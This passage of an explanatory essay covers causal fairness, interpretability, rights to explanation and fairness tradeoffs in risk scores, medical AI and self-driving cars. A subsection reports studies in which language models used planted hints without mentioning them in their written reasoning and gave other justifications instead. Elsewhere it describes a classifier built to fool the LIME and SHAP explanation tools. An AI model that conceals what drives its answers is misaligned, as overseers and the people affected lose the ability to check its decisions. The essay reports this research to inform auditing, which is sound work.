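X is what the court knows about a defendant, including race. D is the court's decision (1 for detention, 0 for release), and D(a′) is the decision it would have made if the defendant had belonged to group a′. The condition requires that, among defendants with the same X, the share detained would have been the same if their race had been different.

Some people will think this goes too far. A court might accept that actual offending should affect the score, whatever led to it, but object to the effect of policing. Path-specific fairness allows race to influence a decision along some causal paths but not others. Suppose police catch 60% of offences in a defendant's neighbourhood and 30% elsewhere. If he has four recorded arrests, he would have had about two elsewhere, and that difference should not affect his chance of detention.

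Path-specific fairness captures what many critics of risk scores object to better than any statistical criterion does. But the calculation requires knowing what share of reoffenders police catch in each district, and no court has those figures. In the earlier example, police rearrested twice as many people in the first district as in the second only because they caught 60% of reoffenders in the first and 30% in the second. The records would look the same if police caught 60% in both districts and half as many people reoffended in the second. Path-specific fairness requires the court to remove the whole difference between the districts in the first case and none of it in the other.

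Even when people agree on a graph, someone has to sort its paths into fair and unfair. Ganguly and colleagues give a graph for university admissions in which race affects an applicant's choice of department, qualifications, hobbies and address, and each of these affects the outcome. Reasonable people will disagree about whether at least the first two paths are fair.

It is also unclear what it means to change someone's race. A tester can change the marker on an X-ray, but a defendant of another race might have had different parents, schools and neighbours, and it is hard to say in what sense he would be the same person. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that researchers sometimes avoid this problem by changing only the race that a decision-maker perceives, for example through the name on a job application. A court could do the same with a case file. This test is clear, but it covers only direct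 discrimination, and the main reason for using a causal definition was to include indirect discrimination.

### The argument that everyone loses

Nilforoshan and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even if the graph is right and everyone knows the effects. They prove that policies which satisfy these definitions are almost always worse than some other policy the institution could have chosen, even by the standards of people who care about diversity.

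Nilforoshan and colleagues consider a college that can admit a fixed share of 100,000 hypothetical applicants. One group has had fewer educational opportunities and has lower test scores on average. The people judging the admissions policy all want more graduates, but they place different non-negative values on admitting more of the disadvantaged group. For each causal definition they tested, the researchers found the best policy that satisfied it, and another that produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

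The result for counterfactual fairness is extreme. The college has to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their score. The same reasoning applies to a court that knows only a defendant's district and whether the defendant has few or many arrests, if the rule is that different policing must not change anyone's chance of detention:

1. Find the kind of defendant with the highest chance of detention. Say it is someone from the heavily policed district with many arrests, at 60%.
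2. Under the other district's policing, some of these people would still have had many arrests and some would have had few. Their average chance of detention must also be 60%.
3. No chance is higher than 60%, so the average can be 60% only if both kinds of defendant in the other district are at 60%.
4. Defendants with few arrests in the heavily policed district would have had one of those two records in the other district. They must therefore be at 60% as well.

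The court would have to decide by lottery. If the college in the earlier example also knew applicants' ages, and age were unrelated to race, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

Defenders of causal fairness can reply that the lottery follows only if a change of race would affect similar people in different and unpredictable ways. If changing race shifted everyone's test score by the same number of points, the college could correct for that number and rank applicants as usual, as Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge. Kusner and colleagues' method similarly uses the part of a person's record that group membership doesn't explain. But real effects of race are unlikely to be so uniform.

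Another reply is that the theorem compares policies only by their results. It doesn't cover the preferences of someone who believes that a person's race should never count against them, even when letting it count would produce better results. This is a serious position in a criminal court, because a defendant can object to unequal treatment without showing that it lowers overall welfare.

The better policies also generally set a different threshold for each group, which US law now probably forbids in both admissions and detention. If so, their existence is a weak argument against a policy that the law allows. The general theorem doesn't establish how much better these policies are, so the loss from not using them could be tiny in some cases.

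The objection is still strong enough to rule out imposing counterfactual fairness on a score as a formula. The causal graph may be more useful for finding the source of a disparity. If much of the disparity comes from arrests for minor drug offences in heavily policed areas, a county can drop those arrests from the score without calculating what anyone's life would have been like if they were of another race.

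### When plain prediction is enough

Causal requirements are hard to check because they call for experiments or disputable assumptions. A specification can often do without a prediction under intervention if the decision can't change the thing the model predicts. For example, nothing a dermatologist does after photographing a mole changes whether it was a melanoma in the photograph. Sensitivity, specificity and calibration then measure what the clinic needs to know, provided someone has also checked that the model doesn't rely on shortcuts such as markers in the image. The same applies to detecting a pedestrian, but predicting whether the driver in the next lane will brake does require a prediction under intervention, because that driver may brake only if the car pulls out.

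Whether a bail tool needs to predict causal effects depends on the judge's options. A judge who can only release or detain needs to know the risk if the defendant goes free, and records of released people may be a fair guide to that risk if judges have mostly based their decisions on recorded facts. If the judge can also order a text-message reminder or a ride to court, the tool needs to estimate how much each would help. Two defendants may both have a 40% chance of missing their hearing, one because he means to flee and the other because she has no car. A judge who sees only the 40% score can't tell which of them needs only a ride.

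## Specifying interpretability and the right to reasons

If a defendant's risk score is high because she has no car, a judge can order a ride to court for her, but only if someone tells the judge the reason. People who want reasons like this often write that a model must be "interpretable" or "explainable", but no test can show that a model has violated a requirement this vague. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain something, or present it in understandable terms, to a human, and notes that researchers mostly judge it by "you'll know it when you see it". A usable requirement must also state who has to understand what, and what they need to do with that understanding.

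### Who needs to understand what

A doctor who gets a sepsis alert may have two minutes to decide whether to act on it. Knowing which readings raised the score would help her. If the main one was a fast heart rate, and she knows the patient has just walked back from the bathroom, she can discount the alert without knowing how the model works in general.

A defendant contesting a risk score has more time, and perhaps a lawyer. He wants to know whether the information about him is correct, how much each item counted, and whether a different fact would have changed the result.

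A crash investigator may have months and a team of engineers. The car in the Uber crash in Tempe had recorded its software's labels for objects, so investigators could establish that the label for Elaine Herzberg kept switching. An end-to-end driving model may produce no labels to record. A requirement written for investigators could instead be that the car stores its sensor data and software version in enough detail for someone to rerun the drive and get the same output. Investigators could then, for example, remove a pedestrian's bicycle from the scene and see whether the car brakes. A regulator can test whether a car meets this requirement before any crash.

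Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesize that such differences in time, expertise and scope determine what kind of explanation people need. They also think some systems need no explanation, either because errors do little harm, as in sorting mail by postal code, or because engineers have studied the problem well enough to trust the system, as in aircraft collision avoidance. Explanations are useful when the specification is incomplete, for example because nobody can list every situation in which a car might fail. Researchers caught the pneumonia model's rule about asthma by reading it, although no one had thought to write a requirement against it.

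### Properties that a test can check

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example of a model that people can work by hand. A learning algorithm chose the facts and the points, which together predict whether someone will be arrested within three years of release:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 1 |
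| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 24-year-old man with three prior arrests, none under a local ordinance, scores two points, which gives a risk of 73.1%. If he leaves prison a year later, at 25, his risk is 50%. He may well find it strange that one year makes so much difference, and he can say so in court because he can see the rule.

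Several properties of a model like this are precise enough to test.

- **Sparsity** is a limit on how many facts or rules the model uses. This one uses five. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once.
- **Monotonicity** means that changing one input in a given direction, with everything else fixed, never moves the score the wrong way. Here, more prior arrests never lower the risk. A tester can check any model for violations by raising the number of arrests in many records, but for a complicated model this can only find violations, not rule them out.
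- **Working by hand** can be a timed test. Defence lawyers get the model and 20 cases, and at least 95% of their answers must match the model's output (the figures are invented).
- **Faithfulness** concerns post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the fact. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model actually computes.

The usual measure of faithfulness is how often a simple explanatory model gives the same output as the original. This is a weak test, because two models can give the same output while using different facts. Rudin imagines a recidivism model that uses age and criminal history but not race. Since all three are correlated, an explanatory model might predict its output quite well with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". She accuses ProPublica of a similar mistake, because its reporters fitted a simple model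 that included race to the COMPAS scores and drew conclusions about how COMPAS worked. Her criticism doesn't affect the error rates they counted. A stronger test is to change the fact given in the explanation and see whether the original model's output changes accordingly.

### Three levels of evaluation

None of these properties guarantees that a model will help anybody. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three ways to evaluate interpretability, from the most realistic to the cheapest:

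| Level | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users doing the real task | Doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanations, and researchers count the errors |
| Human-grounded | Often lay people, doing a simplified task | People read an explanation and predict what the model will output |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A program counts the rules in the model |

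At the middle level, researchers can also ask people to choose the better of two explanations, or to say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. The preference test is the least informative, since people may prefer an explanation that misleads them.

Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend evaluating interpretability without human subjects mainly for types of model that researchers have already tested with people. A contract that requires "at most five rules" is easy to enforce, but it rests on the assumption that a judge decides better with five rules than with fifty. Testing that assumption requires an experiment with judges.

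### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. She argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that people can understand, instead of adding explanations to black boxes.

Cynthia Rudin prefers interpretable models to explanations of black boxes, partly because those explanations must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and those people can't tell that theirs is wrong.

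She also argues that black boxes are hard to combine with other knowledge. COMPAS doesn't take into account how serious the current crime is, so judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but many may not know this. Complicated inputs also lead to mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about a person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, independently of one another, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file, compared with about 5% if only five facts were needed.

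Rudin argues that when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and arrests, simple and complex models usually perform about equally well, contrary to the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

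Her main evidence from the courts is a list of rules for predicting arrest within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS finds the list that minimises

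share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the accuracy the developer would give up to have one rule fewer. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which Rudin co-wrote, sets λ at 0.005, so each extra rule has to correct at least half a percent of the training cases. Over ten test sets from Broward County, the rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. Results varied by almost two percentage points between test sets, so this is effectively a tie.

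The list is also short enough for anyone to find its faults. For a woman with three prior offences, it predicts no arrest at 20, an arrest at 21, and no arrest again at 24. The list would fail a requirement that predicted risk never rise with age, and there is no obvious good reason for the jump. A defence lawyer could find this fault quickly, whereas a similar one in COMPAS could go unnoticed for years.

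Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

### Replies to Rudin

CORELS and COMPAS may tie more because arrests are hard to predict than because of how the models work. Predicting no arrest for every Black and white defendant in ProPublica's two-year data would be right about 53% of the time. If the available facts don't allow accuracy much above 66%, a complex model can't do much better than a simple one. Chest X-rays are different because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but thinks developers can build some interpretability into those models too.

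COMPAS is also an odd example of a black box. Experts designed it without machine learning, and Rudin herself writes that it would be interpretable if it weren't secret. The comparison is therefore a better argument against trade secrets in court than against complicated models.

A model that people can read can still be unfair. The rule lists had much the same racial gaps in error rates as COMPAS.

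Some researchers object to the emphasis on understanding. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. He thinks careful testing of a model's accuracy matters more than explanations. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) take a similar view of current explanation methods in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. But testing covers only the conditions the testers thought to include, and ordinary held-out tests missed the X-ray models' reliance on hospital markers.

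That case also counts in favour of post hoc explanations, since Zech and his colleagues used heat maps to see that their model was using the markers. An unreliable explanation can still help a developer find faults, because the developer can check whether each one is real. A defendant usually can't check, so he needs an explanation he can rely on.

For risk scores in court, Rudin's stricter rule seems well supported, since simple models do about as well as complex ones and defendants have a strong interest in seeing how the models work. For medical images, her weaker proposal makes more sense, because it would at least show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by using a model it can understand.

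### How post hoc explanations fail

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one explaining why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a transverse flute. The two maps look almost the same, which shows that a saliency map doesn't explain how the model uses the parts it highlights.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested saliency methods by replacing a trained model's internal numbers with random ones, layer by layer, which destroyed what the model had learned. A faithful explanation should then change completely. Some methods passed, but the maps from others, including guided backpropagation, hardly changed. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that picks out outlines without using the model. A specification can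 require any saliency method to pass this test, though passing doesn't prove that its maps are right.

Two popular methods for tabular data, LIME and SHAP, alter the facts about a person many times and record how the score responds. The altered records often describe people who could hardly exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of criminal history. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They built a classifier for the Broward County data that worked in two steps:

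1. It checked whether a record looked like a real defendant or an altered one.
2. It classified real defendants by race alone, and altered records by an irrelevant feature.

LIME then ranked the irrelevant feature as the most important, although race determined the outcome of every real case. SHAP was harder to fool, but the trick often worked on it too. Requiring a vendor to supply such explanations therefore gives a court little protection if the vendor wants to hide how its system makes decisions.

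Explanations can also mislead when nobody is cheating. Many methods, including SHAP, take the difference between a person's score and a baseline score and divide it among the facts about that person. Suppose two models use only the number of arrests, and both give a score of 20% to the baseline defendant and 50% to a man with four arrests. For both models, the explanation must then be that his arrests added 30 percentage points. But with three arrests, one model might give him 40% and the other 55%. Because the explanations are identical, he can't learn from either whether one fewer arrest would have lowered his score.

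Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove a general version of this. If a model is flexible enough, methods of this type can do no better than guessing whether a small change in a fact would raise or lower the score. They recommend stating the question exactly and then testing it directly on the model. The man's lawyer would change four arrests to three and run the model again. This answer is faithful to the model by construction, but someone has to give the lawyer access.

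### What people do with explanations

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether interpretable models help people. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some participants could see how it weighted them.

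People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were better at predicting its output, so it passed the human-grounded test. But they didn't follow its advice more closely when it was useful. And when a model badly misjudged an unusual apartment, people who could see its weights were less likely to correct the mistake. The researchers suspect the extra information distracted them. The participants were lay people with little at stake, but the result shows that people who are better at predicting a model's output are not necessarily better at catching its errors.

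In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions and X-rays. Without a model, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. Some of the models were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The models' explanations were heat maps on the X-rays.

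| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

The heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, which should have warned the clinicians. But with the heat maps, clinicians recovered only about two of the eleven points lost, and that gain could be due to chance. Another kind of explanation might work better, since a heat map is a poor way to show that a model relies on a patient's age. Still, a hospital can't assume that a doctor who sees an explanation will catch the model's mistakes. It could require a test like this one, with planted errors and a minimum share that doctors must catch.

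### A language model's stated reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A doctor or a court might accept this text as an explanation of the answer just because it reads like one.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models the same questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the other cases, the models gave a different justification for an answer they had chosen because of the hint.

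*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports contradictions in models' answers without planted hints. The researchers asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Some models consistently answered yes to both, with plausible arguments each time. The rate ranged from 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

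The research organisation METR argued in August 2025 that results like Anthropic's make written reasoning look worse than it is. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. When METR made the hints so complex that models had to work through them in writing, the reasoning almost always revealed their use. Written reasoning may therefore be good evidence of how a model solved a hard problem but poor evidence of simple influences on its answer. This could make discrimination hard to detect, because a patient's race or income is a simple fact that can affect a recommendation without the model working through it in writing. The models tested are old by late 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

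People also give reasons other than the ones they acted on. A judge's written reasons are still useful, because an appeal court can overturn a decision when the reasons for it are bad, whatever the judge was thinking. A language model's stated reasoning could serve the same purpose for a doctor, who can check whether the argument for a scan is medically sound. But the stated reasoning can't show what caused the recommendation. To find the cause, a tester has to change the patient's income or blood test result in the model's input and see whether the recommendation changes.

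### What the law requires

The US exemption for software that advises clinicians, as quoted in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), covers only software intended to let a professional "independently review the basis" for its advice, so that they don't rely primarily on it. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm.

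This is a condition for avoiding regulation, so a developer whose software can't meet it may still seek authorisation for the software as a device. Meeting the condition doesn't exempt software that analyses medical images, which counts as a device anyway. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes the disclosure requirements in the previous guidance, from 2022, as virtually impossible to meet. Developers couldn't tell how much they had to show doctors and how much they could keep secret.

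Lawyers disagree about whether the January 2026 revision dropped urgency as a consideration, as Mondaq reported. National Law Review cites new language under which the agency will consider both urgency and the level of automation when deciding whether a clinician can review the basis for the advice. Either way, a product could meet the condition with a well-written label, which doesn't show that doctors notice when the advice is wrong.

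Eric Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scientific validity of COMPAS because it was a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he could see his scores and check the answers and public records used to produce them. It didn't give him access to the weights, though it required sentencing reports to warn judges that the developer had kept them secret. Loomis could catch typing errors by checking the inputs, but he couldn't find out whether most of his score came from his age.

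The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) went further in the case of a woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had weighted certain facts about her equally, and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

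In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that this is a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the company to disclose its formula. The CJEU ruled that neither a complex formula by itself nor a detailed list of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that the company might only need to tell the woman how much the result would have changed if the facts about her had been different. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much she may see. Austria can't have a general rule that excludes trade secrets from disclosure.

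This is almost a testable requirement, because an auditor can change the facts, rerun the model and check the company's answer. But somebody still has to decide which facts to change. The company might truthfully tell the woman that she would have got the contract if she were ten years older, and leave out that paying off a small debt would also have been enough. Rudin similarly doubts that such explanations are enough for high-stakes decisions, because the smallest change that would alter the result may differ from person to person.

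The right applies to decisions that are "based solely on automated processing". According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the CJEU ruled in 2023 that a credit score counts as such a decision if a lender or other company "draws strongly" on it. A judge who weighs a risk score along with other evidence might not be drawing strongly on it, and a separate EU directive covers data in criminal cases anyway.

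Article 86 of the EU AI Act fills part of this gap, because it also covers decisions that people make on the basis of a system's output. It applies to listed high-risk uses, including some assessments of reoffending risk. It leaves out most diagnostic devices and cars, which the Act treats as high-risk, if at all, through product safety law. A person significantly harmed by a decision the article covers can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

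| Rule | Who can use it | What they get | How someone could test compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance | Clinicians | The basis for the advice | Check the label, or plant errors and see whether clinicians catch them |
| Loomis | Defendants in Wisconsin | Their scores and the facts behind them | Compare the facts with the records |
| C-203/22 (the CJEU case) | People subject to automated decisions | The procedure and principles applied | Change the facts and rerun the model |
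| Article 86 | People harmed by listed high-risk uses | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear |

Article 86 is the hardest of these to test. A court might comply by writing that the judge saw a score of seven and gave it some weight. That would explain the score's role but not why the defendant received it.

Britain has left explainability out of its draft safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles call for evidence*, published in June 2025, called explainability a core enabler of regulating AI safety. The department expected it to help regulators once cars are on the road, and inspectors who investigate crashes without assigning blame. It therefore thought explainability belonged in other parts of the rules, where expectations "may be set". The consultation a year later kept this view.

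Of the 61 people and organisations who answered a question about leaving out explainability, 61% agreed and 26% disagreed, the Department for Transport reports. The question also covered leaving out cyber resilience and the ability to drive without human monitoring, so the figures don't show what people thought about explainability alone. Those who wanted explainability included argued that the public won't trust cars whose behaviour nobody can explain, and that leaving it out could weaken ethical oversight and make fairness harder to ensure.

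The department's reasoning makes sense for a document that ministers will use to judge how a car drives, because a car whose decisions are easy to explain may still drive badly. The needs of crash investigators are a better reason to settle the matter early. Manufacturers decide what a car records when they design it, and an inspector can't recover data the car never stored. The requirement needs to be in force before the first cars are authorised, wherever the government puts it.

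## Choosing when properties conflict

Many requirements conflict with each other. A car set to miss fewer pedestrians will brake unnecessarily more often, and a court that equalises false positive rates may have to release some people it considers dangerous. Other requirements can be met without such a conflict. For example, storing a car's sensor data takes up disk space but doesn't make the car drive any worse. A developer should find out whether two properties really conflict before choosing between them.

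### Real and apparent conflicts

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) gives a formal definition. Let A be something the developer wants to maximise, such as accuracy, and B something to keep low, such as the gap in error rates between two groups. Let H be the set of models the developer could use. There is a tradeoff if, for some limit b,

(highest A among models in H with B ≤ b) < (highest A among all models in H)

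Limiting the gap can lower the best accuracy the developer can reach, depending on which models are in H and how the developer measures A.

Some conflicts are mathematical. When base rates differ between groups, a calibrated score can't also have errors balanced between them unless it predicts perfectly, so more data or effort will at best reduce the conflict.

Other conflicts come from poor data. US counties tax homes on their estimated value, and they tend to overestimate cheap homes and underestimate expensive ones. Suppose a county values a $100,000 house at $150,000 and a $500,000 house at $450,000. The owner of the cheaper house pays tax on 150% of its value, and the other owner on 90%. If the county used neighbourhood data to bring its estimates to $110,000 and $490,000, they would be both more accurate and fairer.

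*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) examines 26 million property sales across 95% of US counties. Adding facts about the properties to simulated models improved accuracy in most cases, and gains in accuracy and fairness went together more than 99% of the time. Missing information had caused both the unfairness and the inaccuracy. Better data would probably help less in Broward County, where much of the gap in false positives came from different rates of rearrest.

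A conflict may also come from errors in the target variable. If dermatologists miss more cancers on dark skin, a model that finds those cancers will appear less accurate when scored against their labels. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) cites work showing that fairness constraints can raise accuracy when researchers measure it on unbiased data.

Finally, an institution can change the decision that a score informs. If a high score leads to a text-message reminder instead of jail, a court may not need to give up any accuracy to close a gap in false positives.

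### Four ways to choose

Suppose a hospital has three models for detecting a disease, all with the same specificity. One group makes up 80% of patients and another 20%, and the disease is equally common in both.

| Model | Sensitivity, larger group | Sensitivity, smaller group | Overall | Gap | Missed per 1,000 sick patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 80% | 92% | 15 points | 80 |
| Y | 90% | 85% | 89% | 5 points | 110 |
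| Z | 84% | 84% | 84% | 0 | 160 |

X has the best average, Y is best for the group that fares worst, and Z has the smallest gap. The hospital could use any of four kinds of rule to choose among them.

The hospital sets a **floor**, or minimum, for one property and then maximises another. If every group must have a sensitivity of at least 85%, only Y qualifies. With a floor of 80%, all three models qualify and the hospital chooses X for its overall sensitivity. With a floor of 90%, no model qualifies, and the hospital has to find a better one or go without. A floor is easy to test, but a small change in it can change which model is chosen.

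With a **weighted sum**, the hospital decides how much one property is worth in units of another. Compared with X, Y misses 40 more patients in the larger group and 10 fewer in the smaller one, so Y scores higher only if missing a patient in the smaller group counts as more than four times as bad as missing one in the larger group. The hospital could instead subtract a penalty for the gap from overall sensitivity. X then scores highest if the penalty is below 0.3 points of sensitivity per point of gap, Y if it is between 0.3 and 1, and Z if it is above 1.

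*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) uses weights like these to train models on several fairness measures at once. Results were erratic on a dataset with only 1,000 records, so a hospital with few patients may not be able to predict a given weight's effect.

Under a **strict ranking**, as with ranked traffic rules, a lower property matters only when options tie on all the higher ones. The hospital chooses X if it ranks overall sensitivity first and Z if it ranks the gap first. It doesn't need weights, but it must accept any loss on a lower property for the slightest gain on a higher one.

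**Protecting the worst-off group.** The hospital compares each model's sensitivity in the group where it is lowest, and picks the model with the highest figure, which is Y. This rule can make results much worse for most patients to make them slightly better for a few. It also relies on the least certain numbers. If the hospital tests the models on 200 sick patients from the smaller group, Y's one-point lead over Z in that group is two patients and could easily be due to chance.

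An option is on the Pareto frontier if no other available option is better on one property without being worse on another. If the two properties are the sensitivities for the two groups, X and Y are on the frontier but Z is not, because Y is better than Z for both groups. But if the properties are overall sensitivity and the gap between the groups, all three models are on the frontier. A developer who plots only accuracy against the gap, as fairness researchers often do, can't see that Z is worse than Y for both groups.

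### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. A hospital that replaces Y with Z makes two numbers equal and gains nothing else, but for every 1,000 patients who are sick, it will miss 48 more in the larger group and two more in the smaller one.

Few people would deliberately choose this, but common methods tend to produce it. A rule requiring equal sensitivity doesn't set a level, so 84% in both groups satisfies it as well as 95%. The developer then looks for the most accurate model that meets the rule. Changing the model's least certain predictions closes the gap with the least loss of accuracy, since those predictions are often wrong anyway. Raising sensitivity in the worse-served group while lowering it in the other reduces accuracy less than closing the whole gap by raising the worse-served group alone.

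Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Both toolkits closed gaps between groups partly by making results worse for the group that had been doing better. The researchers also cite a study of computer vision in which most fairness methods lowered average sensitivity for every group. Developers can easily overlook these losses because reports often give only the difference between groups.

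One reply is that equality has value in itself, and that a public hospital that knowingly serves one group better treats the other as less important. Mittelstadt and colleagues answer that making some patients worse off without helping others shows too little concern for everyone, and may stigmatise the group it was supposed to benefit.

Another argument is that people who already get good results will press for a better model only if they share the burden of a bad one. Hardt and colleagues make a related argument about giving institutions an incentive to collect better information. This could be true, but it is a prediction about politics that needs evidence, and in the meantime the hospital misses more cancers.

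The levelling-down objection also doesn't apply when making one group worse off makes another better off. If a care programme has 100 places, giving more of them to one group means giving fewer to the other.

For diagnosis, the objection seems to rule out Z when Y is available. It doesn't settle the choice between X and Y, where one group does gain from the other's loss. Mittelstadt and colleagues still treat gaps as a warning that a model may be harming some people, but they would set minimum rates for every group instead of requiring equality. Raising the worse-served group to such a minimum usually reduces accuracy more. In screening, the loss is mostly extra false alarms, which the hospital can weigh against the additional cases found.

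### The cost of fairness in Broward County

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) gave the best-known estimates of what courts would give up to satisfy fairness constraints. They used records of 3,377 Black and white defendants from Broward County to train a new model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. Its AUC was 0.75, slightly better than the 0.73 of COMPAS. They compared rules that each detain 30% of defendants, choosing the riskiest that the rule's fairness constraint allows.

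| Constraint | Detained people whom the unconstrained rule would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Each rule detains 300 out of 1,000 defendants. Under the rule that requires equal detention rates, 51 of those 300 are people the unconstrained rule would have released, and 51 riskier people go free in their place. The percentages in the last column are relative, so a 9% rise means 109 violent crimes instead of 100.

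But dropping the constraints would leave racial disparities in detention. With one threshold for everyone, the court would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people with no new violent arrest, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

The estimates assume that all violent crimes are equally serious, that detention harms everyone equally, and that the court follows the rule exactly. They also count arrests over two years, although pretrial detention usually ends much sooner and can prevent only crimes committed before then. Counting only that shorter period might not change the relative increases, but it would lower the estimate of how many crimes a court could prevent.

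The estimates are also for constraints that hold exactly, but a court could allow a gap of, say, five percentage points. The first decisions to change would be those for people just above and just below the threshold, whose risks hardly differ, so the loss from halving a gap should be much less than half the loss from closing it. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) found something similar on the COMPAS data. Some models reduced the difference in how often the two groups were flagged by up to a third with almost no loss of accuracy, while other improvements came with accuracy losses of nearly 33%. On a different dataset, halving the difference came with an accuracy loss of only 2%.

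Cofone and Khern-am-nuai think arrests are too biased a measure to show such a trade-off. They cite survey data in which Black people make up 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of drug arrests. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had anticipated this objection and used only violent crime, citing research that shows the racial mix of people arrested for it matches victims' reports. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that Black people don't commit more violent crime once researchers adjust for poverty, neighbourhood and policing. That may be right, but a risk score's error rates depend on the unadjusted rates of offending.

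Their own experiment doesn't settle the matter, because it mixes the effect of fairness with the effect of leniency. Equalising how often their model flagged Black and other defendants cut the number of people wrongly flagged from 90 to 3, but the number rated low-risk and then rearrested rose from 231 to 421, so the adjusted model flagged 277 fewer people overall. (The article uses "false positive" in two opposite senses, and these figures follow its explanation of the result.) Corbett-Davies and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the number of people detained fixed.

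Recent work has cast doubt on the size of the trade-off but hasn't shown that there is none. Courts may do more good by changing what happens to people with high scores. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest supervising high-risk defendants in the community instead of jailing them, which would make each false positive less harmful. They also suggest raising the threshold for detention for everyone, which would reduce wrongful detention in all groups but release more high-risk people.

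### Accuracy and interpretability

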